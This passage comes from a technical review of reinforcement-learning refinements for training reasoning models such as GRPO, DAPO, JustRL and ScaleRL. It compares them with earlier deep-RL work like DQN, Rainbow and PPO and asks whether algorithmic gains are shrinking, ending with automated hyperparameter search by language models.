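He and colleagues estimate that JustRL used half as many tokens as ProRL-V2 and less than half as many as QuestA. These estimates assume that every answer reaches the length limit and that dynamic sampling discards half the problems. Without the second assumption, JustRL and ProRL-V2 would have used about 140 billion tokens each, and the totals in the comparison with QuestA would be 110 billion for JustRL and 130 billion for QuestA. JustRL therefore shows that a simple recipe can match complicated ones with a similar number of tokens,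 but it is uncertain whether it can do so with half as many. JustRL trained only on mathematics, which all nine benchmarks test, while the original ProRL run used a mix of reasoning tasks.

Adding two techniques to the JustRL recipe lowered its score. In runs of more than 3,000 steps, the basic recipe reached about 55% on AIME 2024. With a penalty like DAPO's on the last 4,000 tokens before the length limit, it levelled off at 50%. Also adding a more lenient answer checker, which accepts correct answers in formats that the basic checker rejects, lowered the score to 45%. The paper did not test the lenient checker without the penalty, so the further 5-point drop might depend on the penalty.

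They suggest the penalty was probably harmful because it pushed the model to shorten its answers before it had explored enough. With the penalty, entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 in the basic recipe. The penalty was also largely unnecessary, since without it the model's answers still shortened from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000, far below the limit. In DAPO, which started with a base model that still had to learn to write long answers, the same kind of penalty came with a 3-point gain.

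They are less sure why the lenient checker hurt. They suggest that strict formatting requirements may encourage more careful reasoning, or that the lenient checker gives less varied rewards because it marks more answers as correct. They test neither explanation. The differences of about 5 points on AIME amount to one or two problems, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the differences could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the penalty's effect, because entropy dropped as well.

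### Reasons to keep a redundant part

Devvrit and colleagues argue against dropping every refinement whose removal has no noticeable effect, because a part that is redundant in one run may protect another. They tested this with the 32-bit output layer. Removing it hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model under the full ScaleRL recipe, but it worsened results on Llama 4 Scout, which is more exposed to rounding errors because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

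They keep CISPO for a similar reason. It is less sensitive than DAPO's loss to the clipping limit, so a developer moving to a new model is less likely to have to search for the right setting again.

This argument is strongest for parts that have shown a benefit elsewhere, as the precision fix did on Scout. Devvrit and colleagues report no such benefit from their choice of normalization, which made little difference both when they added it and when they removed it. A part can also do harm in a new setting, as the length penalty did in JustRL, so its results in one recipe are not enough reason to include it in another.

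## What happened to refinements in earlier deep reinforcement learning

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers refined algorithms for playing video games and controlling simulated robots much as they later refined GRPO. They then re-tested many of those refinements, so there is better evidence about which gains held up and where later progress came from.

### DQN and its six extensions

Deep Q-Networks (DQN), which DeepMind introduced in papers from 2013 and 2015, learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. DQN has no separate policy. Its network estimates the value of each possible action, meaning the total discounted reward to expect after taking it. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. It stores the last million moves in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it by minimizing

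$$\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')-q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\bar\theta$ is an older copy of the network's parameters $\theta$. Training therefore pulls each estimate towards the reward plus another estimate, made one move later.

Atari games count points in different ways, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalized score:

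$$100\%\times\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random play}}{\text{human expert}-\text{random play}}.$$

If random play earns 100 points and the expert 1,100, an agent with 600 points gets 50%. Researchers usually report the median over 57 games because the few games where agents beat humans by huge margins dominate the mean.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six extensions of DQN into one agent. The table's last column gives the median score of an agent with each extension. Plain DQN scored 79%.

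| Extension | What it changes | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Picks the next action with one copy of the network and values it with the other, because the maximum of several noisy estimates is usually too high | 117% |
| Prioritized replay | Trains more often on moves whose value the network predicted badly | 140%, with double Q-learning |
| Dueling networks | Estimates the value of the situation separately from what each action adds to it | 151%, with double Q-learning |
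| Multi-step learning | Adds up the actual rewards from several moves before relying on an estimate | no separate test |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the probabilities of different total rewards instead of their average | 164% |
| Noisy networks | Explores through learned random noise in the network instead of occasional random moves | 118% |

Rainbow scored 223%. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million of the 200 million frames in a full training run, and passed the best result of every other agent in the comparison within 44 million.

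The gains overlapped considerably. Double Q-learning, distributional learning and noisy networks added 38, 85 and 39 points to DQN's median score, and prioritized replay and dueling networks added 23 and 34 to that of double Q-learning. These gains sum to 219 points, but Rainbow gained only 144 over DQN, even though it also used multi-step learning. The sum is only a rough guide, because gains in medians need not add up and some of the scores came from earlier papers with different settings. Hessel and colleagues also switched to the Adam optimizer and tuned the most sensitive settings by hand, so the extensions may not account for all of Rainbow's lead.

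### Which removals hurt

Hessel and colleagues then removed each extension from Rainbow in turn. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step learning caused the largest drops, and the full agent beat both reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. The agent without distributional learning matched the full agent for the first 40 million frames, then fell behind. Removing noisy networks lowered the median score, with large losses on several games and small gains on others. Removing dueling networks or double Q-learning hardly changed the median.

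An extension's gain in a simple agent was a poor guide to its importance in Rainbow, the full agent. Distributional learning gave the largest gain on its own, but removing it from Rainbow had only the third-largest effect. Double Q-learning raised DQN's score by almost half, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference.

Hessel and colleagues suggest a reason. Their form of distributional learning limited predicted returns to between −10 and +10, but actual returns were often above 10. The limit made the estimates too low, which probably offset the overestimation that double Q-learning was meant to correct. This resembles the overlap in ScaleRL between the 32-bit output layer and CISPO.

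*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, concludes that Rainbow's components fix different failures and often complement each other. That conclusion fits prioritized replay and multi-step learning better than it fits double Q-learning. The smaller differences in Rainbow's published results are also uncertain because the results came from a single run, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021).

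### Rainbow on smaller problems

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) repeated the tests on problems that required less computation. They estimated that training an agent on all 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, takes about 34,200 GPU-hours. Their four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, took less than two hours per run on an ordinary processor. The results were inconclusive after ten runs of each version, so they increased the number to 100. They also used five miniature Atari games, with ten runs each.

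Combining all six extensions again gave the best overall agent, but the value of each extension varied between tasks. Adding distributional learning to DQN sometimes lowered the score, for example on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. Removing it from Rainbow raised the score on two other tasks. A developer who had tested only on those tasks would have rejected distributional learning, although it gave the largest gain on Atari of any extension added on its own.

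The choice of optimizer and loss, which was not among Rainbow's refinements, also mattered. The original DQN used the RMSProp optimizer and the Huber loss, which penalizes large errors less than the squared error does. Switching to Adam and the squared error improved DQN on the great majority of 60 Atari games. On the small problems, DQN with the squared error sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent.

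Agarwal and colleagues found that the confidence intervals for distributional learning and for DQN with Adam overlapped substantially on Atari. Some extensions may therefore have looked better than they were because researchers compared them with a poorly configured DQN. Comparisons with an untuned GRPO cause the same problem in research on reasoning models.

### PPO and its implementation details

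Policy-gradient research had a similar problem with details that papers barely mentioned. PPO became popular partly because it outperformed Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits each update by bounding the KL divergence between the old and new policies. PPO replaced that bound with clipping, and most readers credited clipping with the improvement.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code, including reward scaling, a special way of initializing the network, and a learning rate that falls during training. They tested PPO and TRPO with and without such changes on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, training at least 80 agents for each score.

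| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| Standard PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with code changes but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the code changes, PPO trailed by 56 points on Walker2d and led by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. When both algorithms had such changes, TRPO beat PPO by 224 points on Humanoid. The changes raised TRPO's score on that task by 444 points and PPO's by 132, so their effect also depended on the algorithm.

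Engstrom and colleagues concluded that clipping was often no more important than the code changes. The results for PPO without clipping support this on Hopper and Humanoid. On Walker2d, however, removing clipping lowered the score by 425 points and the confidence intervals did not overlap, even though the researchers had searched for the code changes that best suited the version without clipping.

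Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studied implementation choices on a much larger scale, building more than 50 of them into one program and training over 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks. They started from settings known to work and varied a group of related choices at random, because testing one choice at a time can mislead when choices interact, and randomizing every choice makes most runs fail. They then looked at which values were common among the best 5% of results.

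PPO's loss did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. This larger study did not test TRPO, so its results do not contradict Engstrom and colleagues or show that clipping is better than TRPO's bound. The plain policy gradient did poorly, probably because it cannot handle repeated updates on the same data. Both studies therefore support limiting the update in some way.

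The starting policy had a surprisingly large effect. Using smaller initial weights in the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Clipping the critic's updates, one of the changes in the standard PPO code, hurt performance at every threshold tested. Normalizing advantages within each batch made little difference, and the same was true in ScaleRL's later tests on reasoning models.

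### Too few runs to rank algorithms

Even careful comparisons can mislead when they include only a few runs. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found that random seeds, settings and code libraries could make results hard to reproduce. In one test, described in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran the same algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked as if they came from different algorithms. Every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

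Agarwal and colleagues examined this problem on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times, then sampled smaller sets of those runs to see how much a published score could vary. They found that reliable estimates of median scores require about 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used three or five.

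The median was also biased when there were few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from five runs exceeded the median from 100 runs by 0.03 on average, on a scale where 1 is human performance. That is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over an older method. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It ignores extreme results but still uses half of the data, so it needs fewer runs than the median.

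Some apparent progress came from different scoring rules. The published result for CURL, another agent tested on Atari 100k, was a maximum over several evaluations, while the usual practice is to report performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, a version of Rainbow retuned for short training, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

Similar problems appeared on other benchmarks. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on. Rankings on the full Atari benchmark also changed with the performance measure. These results cast doubt on small gains and close rankings, but Obando-Ceron and Castro also found in repeated runs that combining Rainbow's extensions was beneficial.

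### Progress after Rainbow

Further refinements of the same kind brought little clear improvement over Rainbow. M-IQN, from 2020, combined a newer form of distributional learning with a change to the reward. Its reported median score was higher than Rainbow's, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Rainbow was competitive in that comparison even without double Q-learning, dueling networks and noisy networks, which were half of its six original refinements.

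Broader measures show much more progress. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, counted the frames each algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. The number needed to match DQN halved about every 11 months, and estimates of the halving time for four reference scores ranged from 10 to 18 months. Dorner relied on published training curves, so differences in tuning and evaluation may have affected the trend.

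Progress was uneven. Dorner found little improvement in 2016 and suggested that researchers had made most of the easy improvements in 2015, before distributional learning made new ones possible in 2017. This would be an example of fishing-out, the tendency of a field to find its easier ideas first, followed by a recovery. The best sample efficiency in Dorner's data dates from 2018, with no improvement on the full benchmark in 2020. However, the data lacked a training curve for DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, which might have set a new record.

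The median score rose from 79% with DQN in February 2015 to 223% with Rainbow in October 2017, doubling about every 21 months. It then doubled about every 15 months until MuZero, which reached 731% after 200 million frames. Progress on this measure sped up after Rainbow, but only because of a new component. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero as an agent that learns to predict how a game will develop and searches through possible moves before acting, neither of which DQN or Rainbow does.

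More training data also raised scores. The largest number of frames used per game grew from 200 million for DQN to 90 billion for Agent57, a 450-fold increase in about five years. Dorner estimated that the best median score doubled every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, but every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. On that basis, roughly half of the progress came from extra frames, and the rest came from better algorithms and more computation per frame.

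The goal changed as well. *Agent57* (2020) aimed to beat the human score on all 57 games, including those where earlier agents had failed, so its progress might not show in the median. A later agent, MEME, needed far less data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that on the game Alien, Agent57 scored 3,094 after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 41,049 after only 200 million. Sample efficiency therefore improved again after the pause that Dorner observed in 2020.

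Large gains also came from retuning an old algorithm. DER kept Rainbow's components but used settings chosen for short training runs, and *CURL* (2020) describes it as an improved configuration for 100,000 steps. Such retuning made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient, mainly by updating the network more often for each frame of play. One version needed 32 times as much computation per frame. Dorner therefore attributed the gain mostly to renewed interest in learning from little data rather than to new ideas.

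Agents continued to improve on Atari 100k. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) lists DER as beating the human score on 2 of the 26 games and SPR on 6. The paper's own agent, BBF, which uses a larger network, did so on 12, and EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, on 14. BBF differs from DER in several parts of the algorithm as well as in network size, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of refinements alone.

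### Comparison with reasoning models

Some refinements have close counterparts in the training of reasoning models. Prioritized replay and dynamic sampling both focus training on data the model can still learn from, and each seemed to be among the most valuable parts of its method. C3PO adds noise to a language model's parameters for much the same reason that noisy networks add it to the parameters of Atari agents. PPO's code changes and the rounding differences between generation and training programs are both details outside the main algorithm that could matter more than the choice of algorithm.

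However, Atari agents usually begin with random networks and learn all their skill through reinforcement learning, while reasoning models begin with knowledge from pretraining, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add. The effect of the initial policy in Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments suggests that the starting point can matter even without pretraining.

Rewards also have a simpler structure in reasoning tasks than in Atari games, where an agent receives many rewards as it plays. Double Q-learning, dueling networks, multi-step learning and distributional learning all change how an agent estimates future rewards. GRPO doesn't need these estimates because it uses one reward for the complete answer. Many ideas that improved DQN therefore have no direct use in GRPO, although some could still help methods with a critic.

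Atari scores can also double repeatedly, because an agent can keep improving far beyond 100% of human performance, whereas accuracy on a mathematics test cannot exceed 100%. As a model approaches that limit, its gains in percentage points must eventually shrink, even if researchers keep finding equally good ideas.

Finally, training a reasoning model takes far more compute than training a small simulated robot. Even the short Dr. GRPO run used 216 GPU-hours. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents, and repeating the Dr. GRPO run that many times would take 54 million GPU-hours. Researchers can therefore test far fewer combinations of settings and seeds on reasoning models, so a refinement with little benefit may stay in use longer.

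## Whether the gains are getting smaller

Progress on Atari paused in 2016 and resumed a year later, so a run of small gains doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have run out of good ideas. The record for reasoning models is shorter, and only a few series of results use the same starting model throughout. In some of these series the last gains are smaller, but a shortage of ideas is one of several possible reasons.

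### What fishing-out predicts

The idea of fishing-out comes from the economics of growth. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested for it by measuring research productivity:

$$\text{research productivity}=\frac{\dot A/A}{S},$$

where $\dot A/A$ is the growth rate of whatever the research improves and $S$ is the number of researchers. Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress was steady while research productivity fell. Growth models of the kind that Jones has published since the 1990s describe this with

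$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\alpha\,S\,A^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>0.$$

With $\beta=1$, a field that has doubled $A$ needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

For a training algorithm, a natural choice of $A$ is compute efficiency. Suppose 100 researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given score in one year, and 400 researchers halve it again in the next. The gain is the same in both years, but research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. Points per paper is a different measure, which falls whenever several groups publish the same improvement. In March 2025, for example, ByteDance's method and Dr. GRPO both replaced GRPO's averaging by answer within a few days of each other.

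There are only rough signs of how much research has gone into these algorithms. Liu and colleagues at Alibaba mentioned hundreds of publications in 2025. The newsletter Turing Post lists 15 methods in its 2026 guide and dates five of them to that year, but the list covers only highlights. Without a measure of research effort, one can't calculate the field's research productivity, only ask whether the gains are shrinking.

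### Other causes of shrinking gains

Gains can shrink for at least four other reasons, and each should leave a different trace.

| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fishing-out | Compute savings per unit of research fall, on new tests and new models too |
| A benchmark near its limit | Gains return on a harder test |
| A ceiling set by the starting model | Gains return with a stronger starting model |
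| Stronger comparison methods | Gains over the latest recipe shrink, but gains over plain GRPO do not |
| Better statistics | Older gains also shrink when researchers measure them again |

Strong models score close to the maximum on AIME. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.0% on AIME 2026 for a model with one billion parameters, which leaves room to gain fewer than two of the 30 problems. Scores this close to the limit would be expected to hide differences between methods, and the *Logics-STEM* comparison fits this pattern. GRPO and DAPO both scored above 90% on AIME 2024, with GRPO slightly ahead, but DAPO led by 3.3 points on a different competition. One way to allow for the limit is to measure the share of remaining errors that a method removes. By this measure, a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 90% to 92%, since each removes a fifth of the errors.

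The methods used for comparison have also become stronger. In a post on a training recipe called JustRL II, the MiniCPM RL Team call their baseline run standard GRPO, but it uses dynamic sampling and subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the spread. In early 2025, omitting that division was one of the two changes that made up Dr. GRPO, and dynamic sampling was the most valuable step in DAPO. A new method's measured gain over this baseline therefore excludes the gains from both changes.

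Better statistics also contribute to the smaller reported gains. DeepScaleR's published score on AIME 2024 was 14 points above its starting model's, but when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested it, they found a gain of only 8. If papers from 2025 overstated their gains and later papers use more careful measurements, the reported gains would shrink even if the true ones stayed the same.

### Four months on Qwen2.5-32B

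Several groups trained the Qwen2.5 32B base model and tested it on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's R1-Zero method reached 47.0% in January 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero 48.1% in February, *DAPO* 50% in March and *VAPO* 60.4% in April. Each result improved on the one before by a larger margin, first 1.1 points, then 1.9 and then 10.4.

ByteDance's own runs show the opposite trend. Its plain GRPO scored 30%, so DAPO gained 20 points and removed 29% of the errors. VAPO then gained 10.4 points and removed 21% of the remaining errors. The direction of the trend therefore depends on whose GRPO result is the baseline. VAPO is an awkward end point in either case, because it builds on PPO with a critic, and ByteDance's plain PPO scored only 5%.

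Best scores also don't measure gains in training speed. In June 2025, MiniMax reported that CISPO matched DAPO's score on this model in half as many steps. If each step used about the same amount of compute, CISPO would be twice as compute-efficient, but a table of record scores would show no progress.

Cost makes it hard to extend the series. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a later refinement, used a 7-billion-parameter model for most of its early experiments because 32-billion-parameter runs were too expensive. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 22% with GRPO, 36% with DAPO and 40% with FIPO. DAPO thus made 18% fewer errors than GRPO, and FIPO made 6% fewer than DAPO. The three methods' scores were much closer on AIME 2025, where FIPO scored 19%.

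The paper attributes this narrowing to a reasoning ceiling in 7-billion-parameter models. The benchmark's maximum score can't be the reason, since the model still fails four out of five problems. But Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have included the AIME 2024 problems, which could have inflated the gaps on that older test.

### Ten months on a 1.5-billion-parameter model

The other long series starts from the small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. JustRL (He et al.) reports results for this starting model and three of its successors on nine mathematics benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the total number of tokens that training would have generated if every answer had reached the length limit.

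| Model | Date | Average score | Remaining errors removed | Token budget, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | January 2025 | 37.7 | – | – |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | 44.9 | 12% | 22 |
| ProRL-V2 | August 2025 | 53.1 | 15% | 140–280 |
| JustRL | November 2025 | 54.9 | 4% | 144 |

DeepScaleR's budget in this table is ten times the 2.2 billion tokens that He and colleagues print, because their figure probably has an error in its exponent. By their own figures, DeepScaleR trained for 1,750 steps with 128 problems per step and 8 answers per problem, or 1.79 million answers. The length limit rose in stages from about 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, so these answers could contain up to 22 billion tokens in total. The same calculation for JustRL gives 144 billion, which matches the printed total. For ProRL-V2, the higher figure assumes that dynamic sampling discarded half of all groups.

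The three steps added 7.2, 8.2 and 1.8 points. The apparent slowdown came at the only step without a large increase in compute. ProRL-V2's token budget was 6 to 13 times DeepScaleR's, while JustRL's was at most slightly larger than ProRL-V2's. The 8.2 points gained between February and August may therefore owe more to longer training than to better algorithms.

The last step, JustRL, also brought no new idea. It is GRPO without a KL penalty and with the wider clipping limit from DAPO, so researchers could have run it in March 2025. Of the nine techniques that He and colleagues track, earlier recipes used three each from January to March and between five and seven from May to August. In this setting, the additional techniques did not produce a better score than JustRL's simple recipe did with a similar budget.

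This is evidence that the later techniques added little here. It doesn't show that they added less than earlier ones, because DeepScaleR's 7.2 points are the gain from reinforcement learning as a whole. A comparison of algorithms would need scores at equal compute. JustRL had used as much compute as DeepScaleR's entire run after about 670 steps, but He and colleagues give the nine-benchmark average only for the finished model.

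The 1.8-point step is also uncertain. JustRL's training curve rises to 58% on AIME 2024, but its final evaluation gives 52.6%. On the same test, JustRL's lead over ProRL-V2 is 0.7 points.

BroRL tried to improve on ProRL-V2 by sampling far more answers per problem. It trained that model for another 191 steps with 512 answers to each problem, for a total of 12.5 million, compared with 9 million in the whole JustRL run. The BroRL scores listed in the JustRL paper average 59.4 across five benchmarks, against 59.3 for ProRL-V2. The score on AIME 2024 rose by 5.6 points, while the score on a set of olympiad problems fell by 6.3. The nearly unchanged average could mean that the model was near its limit, but the BroRL scores come from its own developers, who may have evaluated differently. JustRL averages 60.5 on the same five benchmarks.

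A shorter series of results on another small model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, follows the same pattern. The average over the nine benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 63.8% with QuestA and then to 64.3% with JustRL. Here too, the second step replaced an elaborate recipe with a simple one.

### Small gains from a lower level

Papers from 2026 still use DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model. The results in *R³* (2026), which combines replay, reflection and ranking rewards, look like a clear case of shrinking gains. On its five benchmarks, DeepScaleR gained 8.4 points over the starting model, a second version of FastCuRL gained another 3.7, and R³ added 0.6. But the scores that He and colleagues published for the same five benchmarks suggest a different interpretation of these gains.

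| Scores from | Starting model | DeepScaleR | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R³ | 47.8 | 56.2 | 60.6 (R³) |
| He and colleagues | 51.8 | 59.1 | 70.9 (JustRL) |

The starting model scores 4 points higher in the second row, so the two evaluations differ. Even so, JustRL gained 19 points over its starting model in November 2025, and R³ gained 13 in January 2026. The small step to R³ is the last in its own table, but JustRL, a simple recipe with a long training run, had apparently gone well beyond R³ two months earlier.

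*Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) also compares methods at a low level of performance. Its method, POPO, averaged 59.9% on five benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 57.0%. JustRL averages 68.4% on the same benchmarks in the evaluation by He and colleagues. The GRPO run scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, almost the same as the starting model before any reinforcement learning. A 3-point lead over such a run does not show how much POPO would add to a model that had already trained for thousands of steps.

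Neither paper adds a later point to the series. Many researchers have only enough compute for short runs, so they compare methods in the range where scores still rise quickly with training. Whether gains shrink or grow in that range is weak evidence about the limits of long runs.

### Larger gains claimed in 2026

Some papers from 2026 report gains well above a point or two. *Re²* (2026) reports average gains over DAPO of 5.8 points on the Qwen2.5 7B base model and 5.5 on the 14B version. The 7B model averaged 11.1% on AIME 2024 and 2025 with DAPO and 18.1% with Re². Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used plain PPO on the same base model in February 2025, averaged 17.7% in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The training data and evaluation differed, but Re² seems to have beaten a weak DAPO run and roughly matched the older PPO recipe.

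*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) has better evidence. Its method, DA3PO, amplifies the advantages on hard problems by an amount that depends on a setting $\lambda$, where $\lambda=1$ is ordinary DAPO. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 increased the Qwen3 4B base model's average pass@1 on seven benchmarks from 34.6% to 39.6%. On one of them, AIME 2026, the score rose from 12.7% to 17.2%. The competition took place after Qwen3's release, so the model cannot have memorized its problems in pretraining.

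These five points rest on a single result per setting, with no repeated runs reported. If they hold up, they would be a large gain from a choice that researchers had already debated for more than a year. Dividing advantages by the group's spread also shifts weight towards hard problems, though it does the same for very easy ones. Researchers can evidently still find improvements by revisiting old questions, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of fishing-out.

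Other large figures depend on the measure. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports pass@256 gains over ordinary training of up to 25.6 points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, where ordinary training left the model 13.3 points below its starting level and the curriculum took it 12.2 points above, so about half of the gain came from avoiding a loss. On the same test, ordinary training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 by 16.7 points and the curriculum raised it by 6.7. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the curriculum finished 3.3 points behind ordinary training. These results matter to someone who can check hundreds of answers.

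New kinds of refinement also continue to appear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, add a check on whether the previous update helped. Their method, PIPO, compares the average reward of the current batch, $\mu_t$, with the mean and standard deviation over the last few batches:

$$\xi_t=\frac{\mu_t-\mu_{\text{past}}}{\sigma_{\text{past}}}.$$

If $\xi_t$ is positive, the program repeats the previous batch's update in the same direction, and if negative, it partly reverses that update. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains when they add this check to PPO, GRPO and other algorithms.

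The signal must be very noisy. Suppose each batch has 128 problems with 8 answers each, and success rates vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.35 around an average of 0.5. Chance alone then changes the average reward by about 0.03 from batch to batch, while a run whose reward rises by 0.2 over 500 steps improves by only 0.0004 per step. The check might still stop a sudden collapse, which would improve stability more than learning.

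The most carefully repeated gains of 2026 are smaller than most of these claimed gains. VEPO beat GRPO by 2.2 points and C3PO by 0.9, each over three seeds. Few gains from 2025 were tested comparably, so we can't conclude that they were larger.

### What developers have kept

The refinements that developers still use are another sign of which ideas mattered. DAPO's upper clipping limit of 1.28 has become a default. JustRL includes it in its baseline, and a practitioner's GRPO recipe in a 2026 paper from Amazon uses the same value. The baseline in JustRL II keeps dynamic sampling. MiniMax still used CISPO to train its M2 series, and the ZAYA1-8B report attributes much of its training stability to routing replay.

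Some recipes have also brought back the critic, the learned value model that GRPO dropped in 2024. Prignano and colleagues alternate supervised training with reinforcement learning, and in the later stages they use a critic to assign credit within long answers. They released it along with the finished model. The MiniCPM RL Team added a critic to GRPO for the same purpose.

All of these refinements date from 2025 or earlier. This fits the view that the most useful ideas came early, but methods published in spring 2026 have had little time to appear in reports on finished models. The sample is also small and excludes developers who do not describe their training algorithms.

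The refinements still in use mostly fix different problems. Dynamic sampling deals with groups of answers that provide no learning signal, routing replay deals with experts that change between the generation and training programs, and a critic helps assign credit within long answers. Developers have less reason to keep several rules that all limit the same update. In ScaleRL's tests, individual fixes made little difference to the performance ceiling when the recipe contained others.

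### New conditions expose new faults

JustRL's simple recipe worked with answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. The MiniCPM RL Team applied it to a 2-billion-parameter model with a limit of 128,000 tokens and about 100,000 problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 61% to 74% in the first 150 steps and then stayed there for another 250.

During this plateau, the average answer grew from 30,000 tokens to 45,000–50,000, and the share of answers that hit the limit rose from 1% to 6–8%. Repetition also became more common. Throughout the run, the answers in 55–70% of groups were all right or all wrong, so dynamic sampling had to generate two to three times as many groups as it used.

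With the critic and some further changes, the model reached 81% by step 334 on what the team describe as the same data and compute. That removes 27% of the remaining errors, close to the 29% that DAPO removed from ByteDance's GRPO. But the 7-point gain is only about two problems out of 30, and the further changes may account for some of it. Other researchers can repeat the test because OpenBMB has released the starting checkpoint as *JustRL-II Base Model*.

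The plateau ended when the team brought back the critic, an idea older than PPO, under conditions that made it useful again. Anyone who had tried only variants of the group baseline would have thought there were no gains left to find. Reviving old ideas in this way can produce gains even when no one discovers a new one.

Fixing numerical precision also produced large gains at a late stage. In October 2025, seven months after DAPO, ScaleRL's 32-bit output layer removed 19% of the errors that remained at the fitted performance ceiling. Researchers had overlooked the mismatch between the generation and training programs because it lay outside the equations they were refining. Once the two programs agree closely, the same fix brings no further gain.

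Training agents has exposed further faults. In one search task, the ratios on formatting tokens became erratic before a collapse, and in training on software issues, routing replay repaired an expert mismatch. Both problems would have been harder to see on short mathematical answers. Researchers may keep finding large gains if they keep moving to longer answers and more complicated tasks, even if ideas run out within each setting.

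### Searching for settings automatically

Language models can now do part of the search for better training recipes. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tunes GRPO's settings during training. One language model reads the training curves, diagnoses what has gone wrong, and proposes new settings and a checkpoint to resume from. A second model monitors each run and stops it if it seems unlikely to beat the best run so far.

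On a music theory test, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30.5% untrained, 44.0% after a default GRPO run, and 61.5% with the best recipe from 16 rounds of search. The test had 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 17.5-point gap between the two trained models is far too large to be due to chance. But this comparison is between a single untuned run and the best result of a search that used much more compute.

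The main experiments include fairer comparisons. On four tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, the system's final scores were 6% to 15% higher, in relative terms, than those of a grid search over eight combinations of settings. The grid varied only the learning rate and the number of trainable parameters, so a wider one might have come closer. On the music task, a practitioner's fixed recipe scored 65.8%, random search 74.4% and the new system 82.2%, so random search achieved about half of the new system's improvement over the recipe.

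The search improved on a single fixed setting mainly by changing settings during the run. In the best music recipe, the system first tightened the settings too far, and validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It then loosened five of them together, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. A last adjustment raised it to 87.0%. When Fang and colleagues allowed only one stage of training, the test score dropped from 82.2% to 72.8%.

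Across the four tasks, the best recipes only ever increased the answer limit and the number of answers per problem, while the learning rate and temperature went up and down. The system changed the weight of the KL penalty in 12 of 13 transitions, whereas earlier recipes with several stages had kept it constant. Without further search, the music schedule nearly matched the full search on a set of science questions, scoring 58.3% against 58.5%. On biomedical questions it scored 36.2%, below the practitioner's 39.0%.

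The results depended heavily on the quality of the language model. In the small test, a weaker model scored 39.5%, no better than the default run. The strongest model scored 49.5% when the reward was the only training measurement it was given.

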